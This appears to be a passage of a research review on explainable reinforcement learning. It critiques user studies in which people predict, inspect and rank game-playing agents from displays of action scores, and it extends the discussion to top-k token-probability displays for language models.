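In the *prediction task*, a common test of whether someone understands an agent, researchers pause the agent before a decision and ask the person what it will do next. A person with a good enough mental model, or understanding of how the agent works, should be able to answer even in a situation they haven't seen. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that asking people how well they think they understand an agent is not enough, and recommend tests like this one. In one of their examples, which would suit an all-action score display, people study an agent's Q-values in several situations and then predict its action in a new one.

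When testing this, researchers have to hide the scores for the new decision, because most agents take their top-scored action and anyone who saw the scores could just pick the highest. People have to predict from the scores of earlier decisions instead, which is harder. A display could therefore be useful for inspecting past moves without helping anyone predict the next one.

### Why right-or-wrong marking fails with 36 options

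A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options, but only 3% of the time on a 9-4-4 board with 34 empty squares. In a group of 11 people, random guessing on that board would give 0.3 correct answers on average. A display that made people three times as likely to be right would raise this to 1, a difference far too small to detect in such a group. Researchers call this a floor effect. The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, occurs when a move is so obvious that everybody gets it right.

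Marking answers right or wrong also treats all mistakes alike. Someone who predicts the agent's second choice gets the same mark as someone who predicts its thirteenth.

Even someone who knows every score may not be able to predict the agent's choice. When two squares are nearly tied, as at one decision in Koujalgi and colleagues' 9-4-4 game, a random draw determines which one the agent takes. A person who knew all 36 scores and predicted the top square would often have been wrong.

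### Partial credit from the agent's own scores

Koujalgi and colleagues proposed giving people partial credit, using the scores the agent has already computed. *Loss in Value* is the score of the action the agent took minus the score of the action the person predicted. *Loss in Rank* is the number of places between the two in the agent's ranking. If â is the agent's action, a is the prediction, V is the score and R is the rank (with 1 as the best):

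$$\text{LV}=V(\hat a)-V(a)\qquad\qquad \text{LR}=R(a)-R(\hat a)$$

(Koujalgi and colleagues print the second subtraction the other way round, which would make the losses negative, but they report them as positive numbers.)

The Four Towers decision with action values of 31, −28, −284 and −313 shows how the measures differ. The agent took action A, which had the value of 31.

| Prediction | Agent's score | Right or wrong | Loss in Value | Loss in Rank |
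|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| B | −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 |
| C | −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 |
| D | −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 |

Loss in Value shows that B is a much better guess than C, and that C and D are almost equally bad. Loss in Rank spaces all four evenly. It is the safer choice when the scores have no clear unit, but it can count a trivial difference in score as a full rank.

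Loss in Value is negative when the agent chooses an action it scored lower than the one the person predicted. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, therefore ignored the sign. In their study of 69 people, the measure showed visible differences between two versions of a display on six of 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong marking showed them on only one. However, ignoring the sign means that someone who correctly names the agent's highest-scored action loses credit when the agent randomly picks a different one.

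### Comparing a group's votes with the agent's ranking

The third measure, *modified rank-biased overlap*, gives one number to a whole group. It treats the group's predictions as votes, ranks the actions by votes, drops any action with none, and compares this list with the agent's own ranking. Take the first d entries of each list and count the actions that appear in both. Dividing this count by d, or by the length of the group's list if that is smaller, gives the matching share, m_d. If the agent's list has k entries, the measure is:

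$$\text{mRBO}=(1-p)\left(m_1+p\,m_2+\dots+p^{k-1}m_k\right)+p^k\,m_k$$

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls from the top of the lists to the bottom. The published results are consistent with a p of 0.9. Suppose six of ten people predict B in the Four Towers decision and four predict A. The group's list is then B, A, and the agent's is A, B, C, D.

| Entries compared | Agent's list | Group's list | Share that match | Weight |
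|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | 0 | 0.100 |
| First two | A, B | B, A | 1 | 0.090 |
| First three | A, B, C | B, A | 1 | 0.081 |
| All four | A, B, C, D | B, A | 1 | 0.073 |
| Final term | A, B, C, D | B, A | 1 | 0.656 |

The weights of the matching rows add up to 0.9, so the group loses only 0.1 for putting the wrong action first.

The original measure keeps dividing by a larger number after the shorter list ends. In the 9-4-4 study, one group unanimously and correctly predicted the agent's fourth move, so its list had a single entry, and the original measure gave it 0.57. Another group split its votes between the best square and the third best and got 0.65. The modified measure gives the unanimous group 1 and the other group 0.955.

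The modified measure is very lenient when there are few actions. If all ten people had predicted D, the worst action, the last two rows of the table would still match and the group would get 0.73.

### The experiment: eight combinations of three layouts

Koujalgi and colleagues recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. They used the three layouts of Dodge and colleagues, which arrange the same scores by decision (Scores Through-Time), by board square (Scores On-the-Board) or by rank (Scores Best-to-Worst). They randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible combinations of these layouts, including one with no scores.

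The participants first played a game against one agent and heard a description of the charts. For the prediction task, they watched an agent called Sky play three full games against different opponents, with five minutes for each. In a fourth game, after each side had made one move, the program stopped, and they predicted Sky's next square and gave a reason. They did this four times. They could rewind the game and inspect the scores of Sky's past decisions, but they couldn't see anything about the next move until they answered.

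At the first prediction, people with a display could therefore see the scores for only one decision in the current game. For anything else, they had to rely on what they had learned and written down during the three earlier games.

| Prediction | Sky's move | Correct answers | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F2 | 10 of 86 | not reported |
| 2 | D2 | 3 of 86 | G3, chosen by 61.6% |
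| 3 | G2 | 3 of 86 | E2, chosen by 44.2% |
| 4 | E2 | 80 of 86 | not reported |

(The last figure is uncertain. The text of the study gives 80 people, or 93%, while a figure caption gives 89.5%, which would be 77.)

The moves explain much of this pattern. By the third prediction, Sky held D2 and F2, and many people reasonably expected it to fill the gap at E2. It took G2 instead, which left E2 as the winning square. Nearly everybody saw that, and people didn't need a chart to predict the fourth move.

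Marking predictions as right or wrong showed no significant differences between the groups. Partial credit was of limited help because so many people had given the same answer. At the second prediction, most people chose G3, which was among Sky's four highest-ranked squares, so partial credit moved them all from wrong to nearly right. Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that no change of measure can separate people who all made the same guess. Only the first prediction produced a useful spread of answers.

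### The group without scores did about as well as the others

The table shows the average losses for each group. Lower is better.

| Layouts shown | Loss in Value, all four | Loss in Rank, all four | Loss in Rank, first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Through-Time | 0.071 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| On-the-Board | 0.053 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Best-to-Worst | 0.077 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Through-Time + On-the-Board | 0.054 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
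| Through-Time + Best-to-Worst | 0.065 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| On-the-Board + Best-to-Worst | 0.067 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| All three | 0.070 | 4.1 | 6.8 |

People who saw no display lost an average of 0.056 per prediction, or 5.6 percentage points of win share minus loss share. The seven groups that saw displays lost between 0.053 and 0.077, with an average of 0.065. The average rank was 4.4 without a display and 4.5 with one.

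None of the three layouts stands out as helpful when the four groups that had it are compared with the four that did not. Averaged over the groups, Loss in Value was 0.065 with Scores Through-Time and 0.063 without, 0.061 with Scores On-the-Board and 0.067 without, and 0.070 with Scores Best-to-Worst and 0.059 without.

The displays did best at the first prediction, where six of the seven groups with displays lost fewer ranks than the group without one. But at the third prediction, the group without a display lost fewer ranks than six of those seven groups, so the advantage didn't last through even one game.

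These averages are also sensitive to single answers. The Best-to-Worst group has the worst Loss in Value in the table but the best Loss in Rank. Most of its Loss in Value came from the fourth prediction, where it lost an average of 0.168 in value and 2.8 in rank. In a group of 11, one person who named a square about 30 places down the ranking could have caused that entire loss. If the whole group had found the winning move on that prediction, its average Loss in Value would have fallen from 0.077 to 0.035, the lowest of the eight.

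### One significant result, and how much to make of it

The only statistically significant result was for Loss in Rank at the first prediction (p = 0.042), and it was unfavorable to the displays. This was a test of whether all eight groups could have had the same average. When Koujalgi and colleagues removed the 13 people who saw On-the-Board together with Best-to-Worst, the remaining differences were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.68), so they concluded that this group was responsible for the result.

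Its members lost 15.4 ranks on average, hardly better than the 16.5 or so expected from guessing at random among the 34 empty squares. None of them named the right square, but this means little by itself, because all 13 would be wrong about one time in five even if each had the 12% chance of being right that participants had overall.

The worse result with these two charts together seems more likely to be chance than overload. The group with all three charts lost only 6.8 ranks, and the groups with either of the two charts alone lost about 7. If two charts overloaded people, it is hard to explain why adding a third would remove the overload.

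The number of tests makes it more plausible that this result is due to chance. If the displays had no effect and the researchers ran one independent test for each of the four predictions, they would get at least one p-value of 0.042 or lower about 16% of the time. They also had several measures to choose from, and they report no correction for this. The simplest correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

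The lack of other significant results is also weak evidence. A comparison of two groups of 11 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a chart. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Everyone also saw the same four moves by the same agent, so the results may depend on the particular game.

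Some participants may not have used the charts. The researchers didn't track what people looked at, and the $20 payment didn't depend on accuracy. Some people also seem to have given up on finding a pattern in the play of Sky, a mutant agent with noise added to its network. One participant who had Scores On-the-Board wrote about a prediction, "I have little reason to support this."

The prediction task can show a benefit when an explanation states the agent's pattern directly. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched an agent, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. With the paper's method, in which a language model writes the explanation, the odds of a correct guess were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. Those participants read an explanation in words before guessing the same action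 again, whereas the 9-4-4 players had to find a pattern in old scores and apply it to a new position.

### The Four Towers predictions, marked again

Koujalgi and colleagues then applied their measures to the earlier Four Towers experiment, in which 124 people predicted a tank's attacks using reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. With about 30 people per group and 14 predictions per person, it was a better test than the 9-4-4 study, but its bars showed scores split by kind of reward rather than total scores.

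The groups' predictions did not differ significantly when marked right or wrong, nor did they on the new measures. The researchers compared the groups on each person's total loss over the 14 decisions, and the p-value was 0.59 for Loss in Rank and 0.87 for Loss in Value. They also built a statistical model of the predictions from features of the map, such as whether a quadrant held an enemy tank. When they simplified the model by removing the least useful variable at each step, the first variable they removed was which explanation a person had seen.

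How accurately people predicted the agent depended on the decision. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation were right, so an explanation could add little. For two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. Anderson and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, also found no sign that any group improved over the course of it. If people had been learning the agent's preferences from the bars, their predictions should have improved, unless the later decisions were harder.

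The group measure was too coarse to add much. Of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations had the best or joint-best result at ten, the groups with neither explanation and with only saliency maps at eight each, and the group with only reward bars at seven. The saliency-map and reward-bar groups got identical values at 13 decisions. Koujalgi and colleagues also report several puzzling values below 0.73, the lowest their formula allows with four actions if p is 0.9 and the agent's list includes every action. Their program may have left some actions out of the list.

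The same participants had described the agent better when they saw both explanations, so describing an agent and predicting it seem to be partly separate skills. Similarly, in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), a redesigned display improved people's descriptions but appears to have made their predictions worse. In Four Towers, Anderson and colleagues concluded that it "remains unclear" whether the reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

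### The agent's scores as the marking scheme

Loss in Value and Loss in Rank are calculated from the agent's own scores, so they measure how close a prediction came to the agent's preferences, which may be far from good play. A participant without a display wrote, "It would be a good move to block Magenta", Sky's opponent. If Sky underrated blocking moves, as an agent trained on random games is likely to, a person who predicted the block would have a large Loss in Rank because they judged the move more accurately than Sky did.

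That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people understand this particular agent. But it means that a low loss is not a sign of skill at the game, and that a person may have a high loss either because they know little about the game or because they know it well and overestimate the agent.

Any errors in the scores also affect the measures, including errors in the scores of actions the agent seldom or never takes. At the first prediction in the 9-4-4 study, the group without a display lost 10.6 ranks but only 0.100 in value, or about 0.009 per rank. The other groups' figures give similar values per rank. The noise in the ten-game training targets was far larger than this. The network averages out much of that noise, but probably not enough to correctly order squares that differ by 0.009, and the study's one significant result depends on that order.

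In Four Towers, the agent's scores were systematically wrong because it had learned to expect penalties for accidentally attacking its friends, though it no longer did so after training. Suppose one attack is really worth 60 points and leaves the tank alive, while another is worth 30 and gets it killed. If the agent wrongly expects to lose 45 points by staying alive, it scores the first attack at 15 and the second at 30, and chooses the second. A person who predicts the first attack gets a Loss in Value of 15, although that attack is really 30 points better.

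Comparing people who see the scores with people who don't is also difficult because only the first group has seen how predictions are marked. Someone who names the second-best square from the previous decision will often get a low loss, at least while the opponent's moves change little, without understanding why the agent scored that square highly. Under right-or-wrong marking, the same person would get credit only if the agent moved there.

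Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by marking every prediction twice, once against the agent's scores and once against those of a much stronger player. A person who does well only against the agent's scores has learned some of its peculiarities or copied them from the chart, while one who does well only against the stronger player's scores understands the game but not the agent. Koujalgi and colleagues also suggest asking each person to rank several moves instead of naming one. This would suit an all-action display better, since most of the scores it shows are for moves the agent won't make.

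## What happens when only the best few actions are shown?

Even with only 36 scores per decision, people found the overlapping rectangles in the 9-4-4 charts hard to read. Many agents choose among thousands of actions, so a designer has to decide which scores to leave out.

### Too many actions to draw or compute

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for Tug of War, the two-lane strategy game from Dodge's tree display. Before each wave of fighting, a player spends a budget on buildings that produce troops, and the number of ways to spend it can range from tens to tens of thousands. If Scores Through-Time plotted 10,000 scores on a chart 1,000 pixels high, each row of pixels would hold ten scores on average, and nobody could pick one out with a mouse.

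Computing the scores can also take too long. *Large-scale Interactive Recommendation with Tree-structured Policy Gradient* (2018) addresses this problem in recommendation systems, where every item is an action and decision time grows in proportion to the number of items. It makes the items the leaves of a balanced tree and has the agent choose one branch at each level. With a million items and three levels, the agent compares 100 branches three times, or 300 options in all. The agent is fast because it never evaluates most of the items, so a display would have no scores to show for them.

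Lam and colleagues' agent ranks the actions with a learned value function and searches only the top 20. For each of these, the search considers ten replies by the opponent, then five further actions and three further replies, for a total of 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted positions. Starting from 10,000 actions instead of 20 would produce 1.5 million. The interface plots the predicted chance of winning for the 20 actions in sorted order, then opens a tree that at first shows only the best line of play. Users can add the next-best action whenever they want. But if the ranking drops a good action, the search never evaluates it, and users can't find it in the tree.

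### Four ways to shorten a display

The simplest option is a **top-k list**, which shows the k highest-scored actions. Because k is the same for every decision, it suits some decisions badly. In the 9-4-4 log that Dodge printed, only one square scored above zero, so a list of five would consist mostly of moves the agent rated as bad. Lam and colleagues found that early in a game of Tug of War, most actions had about the same chance of winning, so a list of five would leave out many actions that are just as good.

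A **threshold** near the best score lets the length of the list vary. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed agents that offer a doctor every treatment with nearly the same expected result. The doctor can then choose between them using information the agent lacks, such as a patient's preferences. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, give a general rule. They rescale the scores at each decision so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and keep an action a if

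$$\tilde q(s,a)+W\ \ge\ \tilde q(s,a_{\text{best}})-\varepsilon$$

Here q̃ is the rescaled score, ε is the threshold, and W is a small random boost. The boost makes people's average results change smoothly with ε, so the best ε is easier to find.

Without the boost, the Four Towers decision with action values of 31, −28, −284 and −313 has rescaled scores of 1, 0.83, 0.08 and 0. An ε of 0.2 keeps the first two actions. However, the rescaled scores depend on the value of the worst action. If that value were −3,130, the third action would score 0.90 and be kept, even though it would still be 315 points worse than the best. Setting the threshold in points avoids this, provided that the user can interpret the points.

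Straitouri and colleagues tested their rule with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. The system faded out burning tiles that fell outside the threshold and did not let players select them. People who played with the system did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent. A short list can therefore still include good actions. But the players were making their own decisions rather than trying to understand the agent's, so the experiment doesn't show that a short list helps explain what an agent decides.

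**Grouping** replaces many similar actions with one. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) tests this on a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart by choosing among 501 levels of force. Agents restricted to a small representative set earned nearly the same reward as agents with all 501 levels. A display could show only the representatives' scores and lose little information, since a push of 40.0 is almost the same as a push of 40.4. Squares on a game board are harder to group, because one square may block a winning row while the square next to it does nothing.

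A designer can also show a random sample of the actions. This gives a fair picture of how good the options are overall, but it usually misses the best ones. If the agent has 10,000 actions and the display shows 20 at random, there is only an 18% chance that it includes any of the best 100. A sample therefore works better as an addition to a top-k list than as a replacement.

All four methods can leave out the action a user wants to ask about. A user who wonders why the agent didn't take a particular action needs a way to look up that action's score, even if it ranks 4,000th.

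### A list of five beside the full charts

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* reports the main user study of a top-k list for a game-playing agent. Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of the 9-4-4 display. The original had the three layouts of all 36 scores. The redesign kept these layouts and added a "Top 5 Moves" list with each move's score and its predicted chances of a win, loss and draw. The study therefore tested a short list only as an addition to the full display.

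The list was one of 13 changes. The others included the legend, the tooltip with exact percentages, instructions, clearer buttons, a game log and summaries of earlier games. The designers also planned a zoom function and a way to return to moves from earlier games, but did not build them.

None of the 69 participants had taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, 34 used the original and 35 used the redesign. They watched the agent play three games and predicted its next move 17 times. After each move they looked for flaws in its reasoning, and after each game they described what had happened and what had helped them understand it.

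The researchers turned these written answers into a mental model score. The agent's creator set the point value of each idea. A participant gained 15 points for noting that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, 11 for spotting a missed win or block, and 2 for saying that it picked high scores. Participants lost 5 points for calling the agent random and 15 for saying that it was learning. An idea counted every time a participant mentioned it, so the score partly reflects how much people wrote.

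| | Original | Redesign | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model score (higher is better) | 109.12 | 129.06 | 0.0489, one-tailed |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.1133 | 0.1264 | 0.089 |

The improvement in the mental model score is barely significant, and only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction as evidence. They justified this choice by noting that earlier studies of the same design method had all found improvements. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.098.

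The prediction error, which is the Loss in Value without its sign, was slightly but not significantly worse with the redesign. The evidence for harm may be weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test appears to have treated each person's many predictions as nearly independent. It has 997 degrees of freedom, while a comparison of 69 people would normally have 67.

Since participants got all 13 changes together, the experiment can't show what the list did by itself. Hamid and colleagues looked for clues in the participants' comments. The 27 people who mentioned the exact percentages or the list had an average mental model score of 143.67, against 79.75 for the eight who mentioned neither. But people who write more are likely to mention more features and also to score higher. The comparison also can't separate the two features, because 11 of the 12 people who mentioned the list also mentioned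 the percentages.

The comments do suggest what people learned from the numbers. With the redesign, participants' odds of saying that the agent picked high scores were about four times as high, and their odds of calling the agent random were about a quarter as high. One participant wrote that it was "clear that X was trying to place moves based on top score".

### Yesterday's list and today's move

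The list showed the top five moves from the agent's previous decision. By the time people made their next prediction, the agent had taken one of those squares, usually the first on the list, and the opponent had moved as well. So normally at most four of the five were still available, and the opponent's move could have changed how good the remaining moves were.

At move 6 of Game 2, the old list was still useful because it included G2, which the agent continued to rank highly. People with the redesign were about 9% more likely to predict G2, which lowered their average error.

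At move 9 of Game 1, the agent played F3, which was not on the list because the position had changed too much. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesign predicted F3, compared with 20 of the 34 without it. Hamid and colleagues suggest that the list drew people's attention away from the board, where they could have seen that the agent needed to block its opponent.

The list can explain only part of that drop. Ten of the 35 people with the redesign chose a square from the list, compared with five of the 34 who couldn't see the list. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers fell by 36 points. The rest of the drop must have come from people who chose neither F3 nor a square on the list. Other parts of the redesign may have distracted them, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

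The list also had only a weak overall effect on which squares people chose. Over the 14 predictions for which an earlier list existed, people with the redesign chose a listed square 3.85 times on average, and people without it 3.50 times (p = 0.013). If that difference of about a third of a prediction per person caused the whole increase in error, each redirected prediction would have had to be worse by about 0.6 in score, roughly five times the average error. The list may have changed more predictions than this, since some changes would cancel out in the averages, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the increase.

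### When the list helped, and whom

In their 2025 follow-up, *Loss in Value*, Hamid and colleagues examined the six predictions on which the two groups visibly differed. The group with the redesign did better on three, where the game had continued much as before, and worse on the other three, where the latest move had changed the situation.

This fits the idea that the list fails when it goes out of date, but a difference in the noise in the agents' networks could also explain the pattern. The agent in Game 2 had a different amount of noise from the agent in Games 1 and 3. Two of the three predictions that improved came from Game 2, and all three that got worse came from the other games. The agent's creator thought the noise made little difference to its behaviour, but the study doesn't rule out an effect.

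The follow-up also compared participants who resembled the designers' imagined user with those who did not. The imagined user is cautious, has little confidence with technology, sees it as a means to an end, gathers plenty of information before acting and likes to learn step by step. Participants with at least three of these five traits counted as similar.

- At move 9 of Game 1, the redesign hurt both kinds of user, but it hurt the others more than those who resembled the imagined person.
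- At move 11 of Game 1, it hurt only those who resembled her. The others did well with both versions.
- At move 6 of Game 2, it helped both.
- At move 8 of Game 2, it helped only those who resembled her.

At the last of the six, move 13 of Game 3, the redesign had opposite effects on the two kinds of user. These comparisons split 69 people into four small groups and rely on visible differences in charts, so they are better treated as ideas to test in another study. The follow-up also conflicts with the earlier paper on one detail. It reports that marking answers right or wrong showed a difference only on the final prediction, yet 20 of 34 against 8 of 35 is a large difference in right answers.

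A designer could reduce the problem by greying out the list as soon as the opponent moves, or by labelling it with the position it describes. An experiment that hid the list while people made predictions would show whether they had learned from it or were copying it.

### The most probable next tokens

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its state is the text so far, and its possible actions are all the tokens in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an answer of 400 tokens involves 20 million probabilities. The network computes them all anyway, but readers don't have time to look through them, so every practical display is a top-k list.

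Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, presents a tool of this kind for scholars who want to read generated text closely. It leaves a token uncoloured if the model gave it a probability above roughly 70%, and shades less probable tokens from yellow to red. Clicking on a token opens a list of the most probable alternatives at that point. Berry asked two models about an essay by Italo Calvino and compared the 26th token of each answer:

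| Rank | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the", 15.11% | **"and", 49.27%** |
| 2 | "through", 13.91% | full stop, 37.19% |
| 3 | "in", 12.80% | "as", 8.17% |
| 4 | **"concerning", 11.76%** | comma, 4.73% |
| 5 | "themes", 11.76% | "during", 0.36% |
| All others | 34.66% | 0.28% |

Bold type marks the token each model produced. Gemini's "concerning" had a probability of only 11.76%, but the list shows that no token was more than 3.4 percentage points ahead of it, and a random draw settled the choice. For GPT-4o, the first four tokens other than the full stop ("and", "as", the comma and "during") all continue the sentence. Grouped this way, the choice was between continuing, at 62.5%, and stopping, at 37.2%.

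The table also shows what a short list can hide. The tool summarises each position by its *entropy*, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Berry reports an entropy of 2.315 bits for Gemini's token, which is exactly what the five listed tokens give when their probabilities are rescaled to add to 100%. Five options can give at most 2.322 bits, so the figure is close to the highest the list allows. The other 34.66% of the probability belongs to unlisted tokens with at most 11.76% each, so the true entropy is at least 2.98 bits, and the model's choice was more open than it appears from the display.

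Such displays depend on companies providing token probabilities. At the time of Berry's paper, OpenAI and Google provided them for at least some of their models, but Anthropic's public interface did not.

### Why another token isn't another answer

Tokens with similar probabilities often lead to different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", which state the same fact but can have different token probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that if a model is certain of its answer but splits its probability between several phrasings, its average token entropy rises just as it would if it were unsure of the answer.

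To find the probability of an answer, one has to follow each phrasing to its end. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out the calculation. Multiply the token probabilities along each complete phrasing, then add up the phrasings that mean the same thing:

$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_{r\,\text{means the answer}}\ \prod_i p(r_i\mid \text{question},r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

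Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, with these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Ends up naming Canberra | Ends up naming Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| "The" | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| "Sydney" | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **81%** | **19%** |

A list of tokens shows similar scores for "Canberra" and "The", though both mostly lead to the same answer. The model is far more likely to output Canberra than Sydney as its answer.

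A list of token probabilities can also make a model's choice of plan look more certain than it is. If two plans both begin with "First", that token can have a probability near 100% even though the model is equally likely to follow either plan. The list shows only the next token, while a chess program prints the expected continuation for each candidate move. Like other action probabilities, the percentages don't show how well each choice would turn out.

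Sometimes a single token does change the answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school maths problems that a small Llama model got wrong. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends", ranked a comma as the top next token, and then left the birthday child out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's bias towards common words, the token "invited" overtook the comma and the model reached the right answer. In all three cases the better token had already ranked second or third, so a top-5 list would have included it without showing that it mattered.

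A token's type doesn't reliably indicate its importance. In those problems the harmless-looking tokens were punctuation marks and common words, whereas *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which branches a model's reasoning at selected points in competition maths, most often branched at variables, digits and operators. High entropy is also unreliable, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that it often picks out choices such as "company" or "company's". That paper instead has the model continue the text several times from each candidate token and checks whether the results differ. This gives much better evidence but takes a lot of computation. With five candidates per position and ten continuations of each, a 400-token answer would need 20,000 continuations.

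### Showing whole answers instead

It takes less work to ask the model the same question many times and compare complete answers. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that draws each answer as a path through a graph of words. Paths merge where answers have similar wording and separate where they differ. When asked to name a Greek god or goddess, a model kept returning Zeus in different phrasings. The graph makes this easy to see, whereas a token list would have shown the variety of phrasing at each step.

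Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of answers in three studies. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. They were more accurate with the list on detailed questions about one set of 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often (by about 6 points), and on questions about the differences between two sets (by 10 points). About 80% of participants liked the idea of having both.

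Samples of this size can also miss uncommon answers. If a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it.

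## Do the displays help people find faults and rank agents?

Someone choosing an agent may want to know how it compares with others and not care what its next move will be. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who can't afford the best self-driving car and needs to know which is second or third best. They designed their three 9-4-4 layouts for such comparisons and tested them by asking people to rank six agents from best to worst.

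### Agents damaged by a known amount

To grade such a ranking, researchers need to know the agents' true order. Dodge and colleagues used their trained agent and mutants of it, each made by adding random noise to the weights of one layer. The noise had a mean of zero, so it raised some weights and lowered others, and they varied the damage by changing its standard deviation. Combining six layers with four noise levels gave them 24 mutants, of which they kept five.

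The idea of mutant agents comes from software engineering, where programmers check how good their tests are by planting small errors in the code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counting how many the tests catch. Mutant agents are just as easy to make, because nobody has to train a new network. They also suit a test of score displays, since the 9-4-4 agent picks its moves from its scores and the noise damages both. But Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may not resemble the faults of real agents, which are often systematic. For example, an agent that never met a certain threat in training might miss it every time.

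Each agent then played 1,000 games against each of the others, and the number of wins determined the true ranking. The last column shows how many of the ten participants ranked the agent correctly.

| True rank | Noise (standard deviation) | Wins in 5,000 games | Wins against random play | Placed correctly by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 |
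| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 |

The agents' ranking depends partly on which opponents they play. Agent 5 beat a random player more often than agent 4 did, so a participant who ranked agent 5 above agent 4 was correct by that measure, though not by the other.

Dodge and colleagues wanted to measure what they call *explanation resolution*. The term comes from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can tell two points apart. An explanation's resolution is the smallest difference between agents that people can detect with its help. Telling agents 3 and 4 apart requires a much higher resolution than telling agents 1 and 6 apart, because agent 3 won only 526 of its 1,000 games against agent 4.

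### Two perfect rankings out of ten

The ten participants were between 20 and 68 years old, and only two had a background in computer science. They came to the laboratory one at a time and had two hours. They chose which agents and layouts to look at, and said what they were thinking as they went.

Two people ranked all six agents correctly, which a person who guessed would manage once in 720 tries. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the right place, compared with 1 for guessing. Of their 31 misplacements, 23 were off by a single rank. Dodge and colleagues also added up how far each person's ranking was from the true one:

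$$\text{ranking loss}=\sum_{\text{agents}}\left|\,\text{rank given}-\text{true rank}\,\right|$$

The average loss was about 4, while random rankings of six agents would average 11.7. People could clearly tell good agents from bad ones.

Participants ranked the top and bottom agents most accurately and the two middle agents least accurately. Some of this pattern would appear even if the agents were evenly spaced, because an agent at either end has only one neighbour to be confused with, while a middle agent has two. One participant was confident about both ends of the ranking but found the middle agents "a little fussier".

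### No favourite layout

The program showed one layout at a time and recorded how long each was on the screen. Two people spent over 90% of their time with Scores Through-Time, and three relied heavily on Scores Best-to-Worst. Scores On-the-Board was nobody's main layout, but four people used it as their second choice, for 10% to 30% of the time. Half the participants stayed with one layout for ten minutes or more before changing, and two often switched quickly back and forth to look at the same moment in different ways.

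One of those two worked unusually carefully. This person opened a game for each agent against the same opponent, advanced every game by two decisions, compared the charts, and then advanced them all again, switching agents 357 times in the session. This made the comparisons fairer, since every agent was at the same stage of a game, but the person still ranked only two agents correctly.

Participants found faults in the scores. One used Scores On-the-Board to conclude that the best agent had "better diagonal defense than horizontal". Another approved of an agent's scores except for the winning move, "which it still didn't rank as 100%". The second participant had spotted a real kind of error, like the low score for the winning move in Dodge's log, but ranked none of the six agents correctly. A fault in one score is weak evidence of how often an agent wins, so finding faults and ranking agents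 need separate tests.

### Counting wins instead of reading scores

Everyone in the study had the displays, so there was no group without them for comparison. Participants also saw who won each game, which was strong evidence about the ranking because the lower-ranked agent won only 16% of games across the whole tournament. Someone could have made a good start on ranking the agents by counting wins and ignoring the displays.

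The number of games people watched fits this explanation. Four participants watched many games quickly, with a median of 13 games at about three minutes each. Five watched fewer games and studied them for longer, and the tenth watched few games without spending long on them. The fast group placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, and the thorough group placed 2. The fast group was also less likely to be misled by flukes. One of its members saw 34 games and ranked every agent correctly, even though the weaker agent won 24% of those games. A member of the thorough group ranked the best agent third after seeing it play only one game, which it lost.

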